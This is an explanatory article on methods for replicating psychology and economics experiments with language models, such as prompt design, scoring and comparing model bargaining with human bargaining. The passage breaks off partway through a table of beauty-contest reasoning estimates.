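# Replicating classic human experiments to test reasoning in language models

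## What does it mean to run a human experiment on a language model?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. Since 2022, researchers have tested them with experiments that psychologists and economists first ran on people. They turn an experiment's materials into a written prompt, collect the model's answers under the conditions that the human participants faced, and compare the two sets of results. Such a test is a replication, although the new participant is a program rather than another group of people.

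The ultimatum game is a simple example. One player, the proposer, receives $10 and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. When the offer is $2, a responder who wants only money should accept, since $2 is more than nothing, yet people in laboratories often reject offers this low. Now suppose a researcher describes the same offer to a language model and it answers "accept". Depending on the wording of the prompt and the aim of the study, this answer could be evidence that the model handles payoffs correctly, that it behaves unlike people, or that it is a poor guide to what people do.

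### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Can you come", after which a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. Changing "come" to "eat" would make "bananas" more likely than "home". To write a longer answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An experimenter's description of the game, the players and the permitted answers affects the model's answer by shifting these probabilities.

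Sampling means picking the next token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above zero, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "reject" 0.3, a researcher who runs the prompt 100 times will see 100 acceptances at temperature 0, about 70 at temperature 1 and about 60 at temperature 2. Researchers have not settled on one value. Of the twelve published studies that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, three used temperature 0 and five used 1. Researchers can no longer set the temperature on some commercial models. Sun,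 Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had access to neither temperature controls nor underlying scores for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

When a language model receives the same prompt 100 times and accepts 70 times, all the answers come from one system, so the 70 acceptances are not the choices of 70 people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes one interpretation, in which the model is a single representative agent whose answer corresponds to the most common human response. Other researchers instead vary the prompt so that it describes a different participant in each run.

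A model's training affects its answers as much as its settings do. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues the $8/$2 scenario, perhaps with another rule of the game, rather than treating it as a request. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further, first on written examples of good answers and then, usually, on human ratings. People score the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Instruction tuning makes replications far easier to run, but it may also make them less faithful, because raters reward helpful and true answers, while participants in experiments often give answers that are neither.

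Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write intermediate reasoning before answering, and this can change the result of an experiment. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on choices such as a guaranteed $5 against a 10% chance of $100. The gamble has an expected value of $10 (the prize times its probability). With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B almost always took the option with the higher expected value. People do this much less consistently. Thinking does not have this effect on every kind of choice. Sun and colleagues turned it on for four Qwen 3 models in a shopping task, where there is no expected value to calculate. It did not reliably make the models less sensitive to context, and sometimes made them more sensitive.

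### Conditions, controls and effects

An experiment compares behaviour across conditions, which are versions of a situation that differ in one respect. The control condition leaves out the thing being studied. An effect is a difference in behaviour between two conditions.

In a shopping task, Sun and colleagues asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. In the control condition, they told the models only that the buyer needed the product. In the other conditions, they added a cue, drawn from consumer research, that made the purchase seem either pleasurable or practical. For example, the buyer had earned a small reward and wanted a treat, or was making an ordinary purchase for no special reason. Every model chose the premium version more often after the pleasure cues than after the practical ones, as people do, and the average model was more than twice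 as likely to choose it.

Comparing the models' choices with a no-cue control showed that most of the effect came from practical cues weakening a default preference for the better product, not from the mention of a treat. Without any cue, the models' rate of premium choices was on average 2.8 times closer to the rate after pleasure cues than to the rate after practical ones. Models can also match the direction of a human effect but not its size. The treat cue raised premium choices by 248% over its practical counterpart, while paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised them by only 36%, although similar changes in the source of money have substantial effects on people.

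In the ultimatum game, the conditions are the different offers. Accepting $2 once reveals little about a model, because a model that accepts everything would do the same. If it accepts more often as the offer grows, the amount is affecting its decisions. Researchers can test the same model on every condition more easily than they can a person, because the model keeps no memory of earlier runs unless those runs are included in the prompt. A person who sees every version of a question may guess what the experimenter is testing.

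### Correct, human-like, or a good guide to people

Studies of this kind test one or more of three things: whether the model gives the normative answer (the one that is correct under logic, probability theory or game theory), whether it behaves as people do, and whether it can predict what people do. The literature often mixes these questions.

Accepting the $2 offer is the normative answer only if the responder cares about nothing but money. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people also dislike inequality. In their model, a responder who receives less than the proposer values an offer at the money received minus α times the gap between the two shares, where α measures how much the responder minds being behind. Accepting $2 out of $10 is then worth 2 − 6α, and rejecting is worth 0, so anyone with an α above one third does better to reject. *Decision and Gender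 Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human estimates of about 0.6 to 1.0. A study therefore has to state what it assumes the responder cares about before it calls a model's answer right or wrong.

Human-likeness needs a stated standard as well. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave human-like answers to all twelve of their short problems, though only six of the answers were correct. The rule is lenient enough that GPT-3's answer to one logic puzzle counted as human-like because it was correct, even though most people get that puzzle wrong. A stricter test compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread among people. By that test, a model that always accepts $2 differs from a human group in which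 some accept and some refuse, even if most accept.

Predicting other people's choices is another separate ability. An economist who would personally take the $2 may know how many others would refuse it. A model could in principle also take it when asked for its own choice, and accurately estimate how many people would refuse. Experiments are needed to test whether models can do this.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models of the GPT-4 generation on 9,831 choices between gambles for which they had human data. In separate tasks, they asked the models what a participant would choose, what proportion of participants would choose each option, and what "you" would choose. They then measured how closely the answers followed the option with the higher expected value, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and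 0 is none. Human choices scored 0.48. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, scored 0.94 when predicting a participant's choices and 0.90 when choosing for itself. Its predictions correlated with actual human choices at only 0.61. GPT-4o thus tended to choose the option with the higher expected value and to predict, often wrongly, that people would do the same. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human participants' choices.

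Those models are now old, but the difficulty remains. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared how people and models judged the fairness of various games. The researchers could instruct OpenAI's o3 to approach the game-theoretic optimum, but found it harder to get the newer GPT-5 to simulate a human novice. Whether models respond more like people as they improve also depends on the task. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a large set of experiments from psychology and economics. The more advanced models responded more like people on tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs, such as judging what evidence implies. Human-like responses on one sort of task are therefore weak evidence about how a model will respond on another.

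### Direct prompts and simulation prompts

The wording of a prompt partly determines which question it can answer. A direct prompt asks the model itself to answer or choose, for example whether to accept a proposed split of money. A simulation prompt asks the model what a described person would do. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe the common form, in which the researcher lists a person's characteristics, such as age, gender and education, describes an experimental condition, and asks the model to predict that person's response. Some researchers build what they call a digital twin by supplying one real individual's past survey answers or interview transcripts.

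In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) wrote the ultimatum game as a prompt. It describes a Mr. Wagner, who has $10 and makes an offer to a Ms. Huang, and ends with "Ms. Huang decides to", leaving the model to supply "accept" or "reject". They varied the names and amounts to produce a sample of simulated responders. They call such a test a Turing Experiment because it has to run on a computer, or "Turing machine". In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to imitate one person well enough to fool a human judge. A Turing Experiment instead requires a model to reproduce the results of a representative sample of participants, so it tests how well the model predicts people's behavior. A simulation in which every responder accepts a $2 offer fails this test, even though each acceptance may be sensible, because real participants sometimes reject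 such offers.

The two kinds of prompt sometimes overlap. A prompt that begins "You are a libertarian" addresses the model directly but asks it to play a part. Researchers also sometimes use direct prompts to draw conclusions about people, on the theory that a system trained on human writing will choose as humans do. The results from gambles are a reason not to rely on that theory without checking it against human data.

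### Two starting points

The field grew from two projects that began at almost the same time. One used cognitive tests to learn about the models themselves. Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment, giving it classic problems in decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. They warned that many of the problems were probably in GPT-3's training data, so they added longer tasks generated trial by trial. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) named this programme in *Machine Psychology*, arguing that behavioural experiments can reveal patterns that performance benchmarks miss.

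The other project used models in place of human participants to learn about people. Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories from the answers of real respondents to American political surveys, and had GPT-3 continue each one as if it were that respondent. They called these simulated respondents a silicon sample. In one test, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe supporters of a party, and human judges guessed who had written each list. The judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to a human. Aher and colleagues simulated experiments instead of surveys. They thought experiments might be harder to simulate because people's actions sometimes contradict what they say about themselves.

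Economists took up the idea in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), by Horton, Filippas and Manning. They named the simulated participant *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. One of their experiments reuses a survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the original respondents called this unfair or very unfair. In a later version of the study, the researchers gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian. Its answers always condemned the increase under the left-leaning identities and were more tolerant under the others. The report on the original survey gives little detail about its respondents, so we can't know which mix of identities would be the right comparison.

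The two projects share most of their methods but treat a mismatch between models and people differently. If a model accepted every unfair offer, Binz and Schulz would treat this as a finding about the model, while Horton and colleagues, who want the model to stand in for people, would treat it as a reason to change the prompt. Horton and colleagues changed the prompt for games about dividing money, in which models without an assigned character chose quite differently from people. They mixed selfish, fair-minded and efficiency-minded characters in whatever proportions best matched human choices in simple games, then tested the mixture on more complicated ones. Its squared error was about half that of the models with no assigned character.

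## How is a laboratory experiment turned into prompts and scored?

A replication on a language model has only text, without the room, spoken instructions, participants and often real money of a human experiment. The researcher therefore has to write the whole situation into a prompt and then decide how to turn the model's reply into data. The Turing Experiments of Aher and colleagues show each step.

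### From an offer to a record

Their program takes the participants' details and the experimental condition as input. For the ultimatum game, these are the proposer's name, the responder's name and a whole-dollar offer between $0 and $10. The program inserts them into a template, the fixed text used to create the prompt about Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang. It then joins the finished prompt and the completion (the words that the model adds) into a record of one simulated session, and extracts the outcome from that record. For the next condition, it changes only the amounts. The researchers can then plot the acceptance rates at the eleven offers as a curve and compare it with the human one.

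The prompt must not include results from earlier runs of the experiment, because the model could simply repeat them. Researchers can keep these results out of their own prompts but not out of the model's training data, which almost certainly include descriptions of the famous experiments.

A name represents each simulated participant. Aher and colleagues took 500 surnames from the 2010 US census, 100 from each of five racial groups, choosing common surnames for which at least 90% of bearers reported belonging to that group. Adding "Mr." or "Ms." gave 1,000 names, which they combined into 10,000 pairs so that each name played the responder ten times. They then checked whether changing the names had a consistent effect or only added noise. If the effect is consistent, a model that is more likely than average to have Ms. Huang accept $2 from Mr. Wagner should also be more likely to have her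 accept $3 from him. In the largest model they tested on this game, acceptance probabilities for the same pair at offers from $1 to $4 had correlations above 0.9. The names produced consistent differences between simulated people, although this doesn't establish that real people with those names differ in the same way.

### Fixed answers and free text

When the permitted answers form a short list, the program can read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling. Aher and colleagues call this a k-choice prompt. Given a prompt s and permitted completions c₁, …, cₖ, the probability of the i-th answer is

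pᵢ = p(s cᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ p(s cⱼ).

Here s cᵢ is the prompt followed by the i-th completion. If probabilities are conditional on the prompt, Z is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted answers, which is the validity rate. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.30 and "reject" 0.64. Then Z is 0.94, and the simulated responder accepts with probability 0.30/0.94, or 32%. The calculation discards the other 0.06, which belongs to continuations such as "think about it". A single query gives the same acceptance rate as unlimited sampling would. If a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, researchers have to sample answers and count the usable ones.

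Rescaling can hide a bad prompt. With probabilities of 0.03 for "accept" and 0.01 for "reject", the formula gives an acceptance rate of 75%, even though the two answers together have a probability of only 4%. Aher and colleagues therefore revise a prompt until Z is close to 1, and only then look at the decisions. They state the permitted answers in the first few lines and avoid phrases that often appear in unwanted completions. If they watched the acceptance rate while revising, they could keep trying wordings until one matched the human result, and the match would mean very little. But a high validity rate shows only that the model answers in the right form. One of their smaller models had a rate of 99.4% in the ultimatum game and tended to reject offers regardless of their size.

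Other outcomes need free text. For numerical estimates, the program accepts only whole numbers. In the simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, the model writes a sentence about what the participant does. The same model then classifies whether that sentence describes giving a shock, using a two-choice prompt and a probability cut-off of 0.5, so a misreading at this step can change the result. Newer studies often use structured output instead. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) prompts the model for a block of JSON, a format that programs can read easily, containing its choice, confidence, explanation and reasoning.

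### What counts as agreement

Suppose that people and a model rate the fairness of four offers out of $10, on a scale from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented:

| | $1 | $2 | $4 | $5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Model | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The model's mean rating is the same as people's, but the size of the offer affects the ratings differently. Raising the offer from $1 to $5 adds 8 points to people's ratings and takes 2 points off the model's. People's ratings range from 1 to 9, while the model's range only from 4 to 6. People rank $5 as the fairest offer, and the model ranks it last.

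The least demanding test is whether the model's effect has the same direction as the human effect, but even this needs care when the evidence is weak. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an effect exists from the human data (πₕ) and from the model's data (πₐ). The agreement score is πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ). With πₕ at 0.95, the score is 0.86 when πₐ is 0.90 and 0.14 when πₐ is 0.10. If the human evidence is evenly balanced (πₕ = 0.5), the score is 0.5 for any πₐ. A fuller version treats positive and negative effects separately, so that strong effects in opposite directions count as disagreement.

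They score effect size separately, on a scale where 1 means the model's effects equal the human ones and 0 means they are no closer than unrelated numbers would be. Even among the simulated effects that had the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size.

A model can largely reproduce the pattern of human responses across items and still get the size of an effect badly wrong, as an experiment on news headlines shows. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. They gave three models the same headlines and labels, along with a description of each participant, and ran the same statistical analysis on the answers. The labels shifted ratings in the same direction for people and for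 all three models. The size of the effect, measured by partial η² (roughly the share of variation due to the labels once other factors are set aside), was 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2 and 0.168 for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Llama's value was more than fifty times the human one. Across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label, however, Llama's shifts still had a correlation of 0.72 with the human shifts, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.2.

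Effect sizes are hard to compare between people and models partly because many measures divide a difference by the spread of the answers, and models' answers often vary much less. A shift of half a point is a quarter of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 2, but a full one if it is 0.5. In the games that Wang and colleagues ran, the average standard deviation, as a fraction of the permitted range, was 0.231 for people and 0.054 for GPT-4o. The same shift in dollars would therefore look about four times larger in GPT-4o, which is a good reason to report effects in the original units too.

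Researchers can compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, applied it to a questionnaire about whether people get what they deserve. He split the human sample in half at random 2,000 times to see how much two groups of people would differ. The halves differed by 0.05 on average, and simulated samples differed from the human one by 0.19. He also tested whether simulations preserved the ranking of participants and the correlation between two questionnaires. Success on one measure was a poor predictor of success on the others, and simulations that ranked participants better on this questionnaire tended to do slightly worse on the correlation.

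### A thousand answers are not a thousand people

A researcher can collect 1,000 answers from a model in minutes, but they all come from one system. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that analysing them as if they came from 1,000 participants makes the results look more precise than they are, even when each run is an independent draw from the model's distribution of answers.

More samples can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose a model accepts an offer 50% of the time in one condition and 51% in another. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal. It is about 0.65 with 1,000 answers per condition and below 0.00001 with 100,000. A k-choice prompt has no sampling error, so any difference counts as certain. None of these calculations accounts for the effect of wording, and an equally good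 prompt might have produced 53% and 48%.

The 10,000 name pairs in the ultimatum game measure how the model's answers vary with names, but they don't remove this problem because every pair uses the same template. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample around independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the raw number of answers. A study that collects 50 answers to each of 20 wordings has 1,000 answers, but only 20 units for judging whether the effect holds across wordings.

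Sampling more answers from a model can make conclusions about people worse. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question to which 40% of people would answer yes, while the model answers yes 60% of the time. A confidence interval based on a few simulated answers is wide enough to include 40%. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around 60%, and from about 18 answers onwards it excludes the true figure of 40%.

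To fix this, they start with similar questions that people have already answered. They find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still include the human result often enough, and use that number for new questions. Adjusted for how much they widened the intervals, this number also estimates how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model. The method depends on having human data for questions that resemble the new one.

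### Wording, order and temperature

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect the results. Lin describes an experiment in which researchers changed the labels in a set of moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the GPT models' preferences reversed. The answer format also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with a list of options in five game decisions, the average choice changed significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and decision. Some of these changes were in the two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, even though the list had no clear effect on their consistency in a separate budgeting task.

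People are also sensitive to wording, so a fair test makes the same change for people and models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested both on two versions of a scenario about a doctor, which differed in phrasing and order. On a composite score, the change had an effect size of 0.003 for people, 0.074 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.460 for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's median moved only from 2.25 to 2.00, and the probability it finally reported hardly changed. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an affordable-housing experiment, the order of questions about nearby and distant housing significantly shifted an estimated effect in four open models. The human shift was not distinguishable from zero. The study did not test whether the models' shifts differed from the human one, so it can't establish that the models were more sensitive.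 Averages can also hide differences between models and people. One Qwen model matched the human effect overall, but not the human distribution of answers or the differences between political parties.

Some newer results suggest that option order matters less. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in models, reversed the order of the options on its rating scales. Models' average scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93, and the mean change was only 0.03. But an average over many questions can be stable even when individual answers change, and a replication of a classic experiment may depend on a single question. Showing each pair of options in both orders is a simple precaution, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls standard practice.

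Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no difference to how consistently four models made economic choices. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which reran 14 psychology studies, found that high temperatures produced more unusable answers, while low ones left almost no variation and led to overestimated effect sizes. These findings are compatible because temperature can change the spread of the answers while barely moving the average. Any ordinary temperature may therefore be safe for a study of average choices but not for one of effect sizes or correlations.

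Cummins simulated 85 real participants in 252 ways, combining nine models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, amounts of personal detail and ways of presenting the questions. Two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real participants, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With one GPT-3.5 setup, the correlation was 0.00 at temperature 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Small samples explain some of this variation, since the correlation in one half of the human participants predicted the correlation in the other half about as badly as the simulations did. But Cummins found a similar problem with 500 respondents when he repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' silicon-sample study. In the original study, the simulated pattern of associations between survey answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Across Cummins's usable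 setups, that correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### Choosing a design

Drawing on experimental economics, Wang and colleagues recommend using the model's default temperature and a fixed random seed (the number that makes sampling repeatable), and assigning no persona unless the research question requires one. For complex tasks, they suggest including worked examples and comprehension questions, as laboratories do. They ask a series of questions one at a time, with the earlier exchanges included, because putting 25 budgeting decisions into one prompt made the two smaller models much less consistent. They also prefer open answers to lists of options, and want researchers to report the share of invalid replies, which only four of the twelve published studies they reviewed did. Refusals can affect which results are included in an analysis. In Cummins's survey simulations, 13 of the 66 setups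 produced too little usable output for the full analysis because some models refused to state a respondent's gender, age or race.

Researchers would also include the human participants' payment rules in the prompts, mainly to keep the two experiments comparable. A model cannot spend the money, and *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that promises of payment had no detectable effect on how well models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic performed tasks such as adding numbers and decoding letters.

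An experiment that copies the human instructions exactly may still change more than one thing. Lin cites a pricing study by George Gui and Olivier Toubia, who raised a product's price in the prompt from $5 to $8. The model treated the new price as a sign that competitors' prices and past prices were different too, and the simulated demand at first rose with price. Stating those other prices in the prompt held them constant but drew unusual attention to them. Telling the model what the experiment was varying restored a plausible demand curve but risked changing the behaviour under study.

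Since no single setup is clearly right, Cummins advises researchers to decide in advance which feature of the human data they want to reproduce, and to report results for every reasonable setup. Anyone who wants to find the best setup should choose it on one part of the human data and test it on another. When he tried this with his 85 participants, the setup that best matched the correlation in the first half missed it by 0.003, but missed the correlation in the second half by 0.381.

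## Do models bargain as people do?

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first ran the ultimatum game as an experiment in 1982. A responder who wants only money would accept any positive offer, so game theory predicts that the proposer will offer as little as possible, which is $1 when splitting $10 in whole dollars. In practice, the most common offer is half the money, and responders often refuse offers below about 30%.

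### Refusing a low offer

Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which makes an offer of $2 worth 2 − 6α to the responder, also gives the lowest offer that a person should accept. An offer of x dollars leaves the responder 10 − 2x dollars behind, so it is worth x − α(10 − 2x). This equals zero when

x = 10α / (1 + 2α).

Someone with an α of 0.1 has a threshold of $0.83 and accepts any offer of a dollar or more. With an α of 0.6, the threshold is $2.73, so the person refuses $2 and accepts $3. With an α of 1, it is $3.33, so the person refuses $3 and accepts $4. The threshold stays below $5 however large α is, so nobody refuses an equal split. In a group of people with different values of α, the acceptance rate therefore rises gradually from the lowest offers to the equal split. A replication on a model has to reproduce this gradual rise as well as the refusals.

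Of the five GPT models that Aher and colleagues tested on the game, only the largest, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, responded to the size of the offer as people do. Its simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. Their decisions also depended strongly on gender. When the offer was $2, simulated men accepted about 60% of women's offers, while simulated women accepted about 20% of men's. Experiments on people have sometimes found gender differences in this game, but not consistently, so the model's average acceptance rates could match people's even if it exaggerated the differences between the people it simulated.

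Later models did not match people better. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) had seven models play the responder, without names or personalities, and ran each offer 50 times. GPT-3.5 refused more often than people at every offer except zero. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less often. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 came closer to the human rates, but as the offer rose, they switched from mostly refusing to mostly accepting much more suddenly than people did. One responder with a fixed α would also switch suddenly, so these models behaved more like a single person than like a group. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the older GPT-3 did better because it had less training on human ratings and because Aher and colleagues had varied the participants' names.

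If models lack variety, a researcher might try to add it by describing different personalities in the prompt. This can make a model's answers more varied without reproducing the way personality affects people's answers. Zakazov and colleagues used adjectives to describe two traits, agreeableness and openness, at nine levels of intensity each. More agreeable people are more likely to accept unfair offers, and so were models prompted to be agreeable. More open people are also more likely to accept, but prompting for openness made every model refuse more often. GPT-4 was the only model in which stronger descriptions of a trait consistently produced stronger effects.

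### Making the offer

The proposer's decision is harder to interpret, because a generous offer may be kind or just prudent. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) simulated both roles in a game where players divide 100 coins, and compared the results with 1,000 human decisions from MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. They used four setups, which they ranked from weakest to strongest reasoning: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 with ten example decisions in the prompt, and GPT-4 with a reason attached to each example.

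With no examples, GPT-4 offered 50 coins almost every time. People also offer 50 most often, but their offers vary more. With examples, GPT-4 sometimes offered 40 as well. With examples and reasons, 40 became its most common offer and 45 its second most common, except at temperature 0. Kitadai and colleagues concluded that stronger reasoning moves play towards the theoretical solution and away from human behaviour.

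The models' offer of 40 coins is nearer to the theoretical solution than the human offer is, but only slightly. In the paper's version of that solution, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts, so 40 is still much closer to the human offer. The responders didn't follow the theory either. In the two setups with examples, they almost always accepted more than 20 coins and refused 10 or fewer. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a threshold between 10 and 20 coins gives an α between one eighth and one third. That is lower than the typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0, but higher than the zero expected of a responder who cared only about money.

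The setups also differed in more than reasoning. The ten examples came from the human data, and the researchers wrote the reasons. GPT-4 may have offered less because it reasoned better, or because it followed the examples. Separating these explanations would require comparing models with and without thinking mode on the same prompt.

The dictator game removes the proposer's fear of refusal. One player, the dictator, divides the money, and the other has to take whatever is left. A selfish dictator keeps everything. On average, people give away about 28%, according to Christoph Engel's review of many such experiments. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues gave the game to eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-V3. They used ten neutral wordings and ran each one ten times. Most models usually split the money equally.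 When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, although the small model Qwen 2.5 7B was more often selfish.

Fehr and Schmidt's model has a second term for this case. A player who is ahead loses β times the gap, where β measures how much the player dislikes having more than the other. Beyond an equal split, each extra dollar that a dictator keeps widens the gap by two dollars, so it is worth 1 − 2β. The dictator therefore gives half if β is above one half and nothing if it is below. An average gift of 28% has to come from a mixture of people, or from motives that the formula leaves out. A language model that almost always gives half doesn't reproduce that mixture either. And since it cannot spend the money, it loses nothing by giving it away, so it is doubtful that a β estimated from its answers measures the same thing as a person's.

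Some models departed from the equal split under some prompts. Companies usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of a user's message. Einwiller and colleagues found that the long system prompt of DeepSeek's chatbot made several other companies' models more generous, while short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little. Gemini gave away a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people give away a smaller share. It was also far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", though the two names mean the same thing. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout.

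A generous player can still be rational in the economist's sense, which requires only that choices follow from stable preferences. Wang and colleagues had models divide 100 points between themselves and another player in each of 25 rounds. The rates for converting each player's points into money changed every round. They calculated an index that equals 1 when a single set of preferences can explain all 25 choices. GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.999, while people averaged between 0.860 and 0.967 in comparable experiments. Both models therefore followed their apparent preferences more consistently than people did on average.

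Researchers have also tried to reduce this generosity with instructions. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, to be greedy, fair or selfless in a longer version of the ultimatum game. A refusal led to another offer, for up to five rounds, so refusing risked less than in the ordinary game. Two fair players always reached a deal. In a corrected analysis from October 2026, the models almost always picked a strategy that suited their assigned character, yet the greedy and selfless ones ended up with less extreme shares than the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes the models' play less extreme. They expected a greedy proposer to claim at least 70% of the money, but that figure is a rule of thumb from the literature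 rather than a distribution of real players' offers, so the shortfall doesn't directly measure how much the models differ from people.

The team also asked some players to reason about the other side's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. This seemed to bring the models closer to the expected shares than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for dependence between simulations from the same setup. The effects of the assigned characters largely remained after the same adjustment.

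### Guessing what the other players will do

Fairness complicates bargaining games, so economists use other games to measure how far ahead a player thinks. In the beauty contest, named after a newspaper competition that Keynes compared to the stock market, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction p, usually two thirds, of the average. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others all work that out and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and one more step of reasoning gives 15. A level-k player thinks k steps ahead and chooses 50pᵏ. When p is below 1, these choices shrink towards 0 as k grows. Everyone choosing 0 is the Nash equilibrium, because nobody can then gain by switching.

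In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, nobody chose 0 on the first try with p at one half or two thirds, and only 6% chose a number below 10. But 0 is a poor choice against such players. In a later experiment with groups of 18, students chose 29 on average, so the target was about 19, and a player who chose 25 would have beaten one who chose 0.

With only two players, a player no longer has to guess what the other will choose, because 0 cannot lose. The target is two thirds of the midpoint between the two numbers, so it is always closer to the lower one. Yet only 10% of students and 37% of people attending conferences on decision-making chose 0 in this version.

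In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave 16 versions of the beauty contest to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models generally chose lower numbers than the people in the original experiments, and their choices shifted in the expected direction when the game changed. None of the models identified that 0 cannot lose against a single opponent. Alekseenko and colleagues interpret the low numbers as a sign that models expect more sophisticated opponents than people do.

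In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2024) compared three ordinary models with three that reason before answering, collecting 100 answers from each. They summarised the answers using a model of play in which each player expects a mixture of opponents who think fewer steps ahead. The parameter τ is the average number of steps that players in the whole group think ahead. With τ at 1.5, for example, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to think one step ahead. This player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses two thirds of that, or about 27.

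These are the estimates of τ for three versions of the game, with human figures from earlier experiments:

| | p = 2/3, 11 players | p = 2/3, two players | p = 4/3, 11 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
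| o1-preview | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 |

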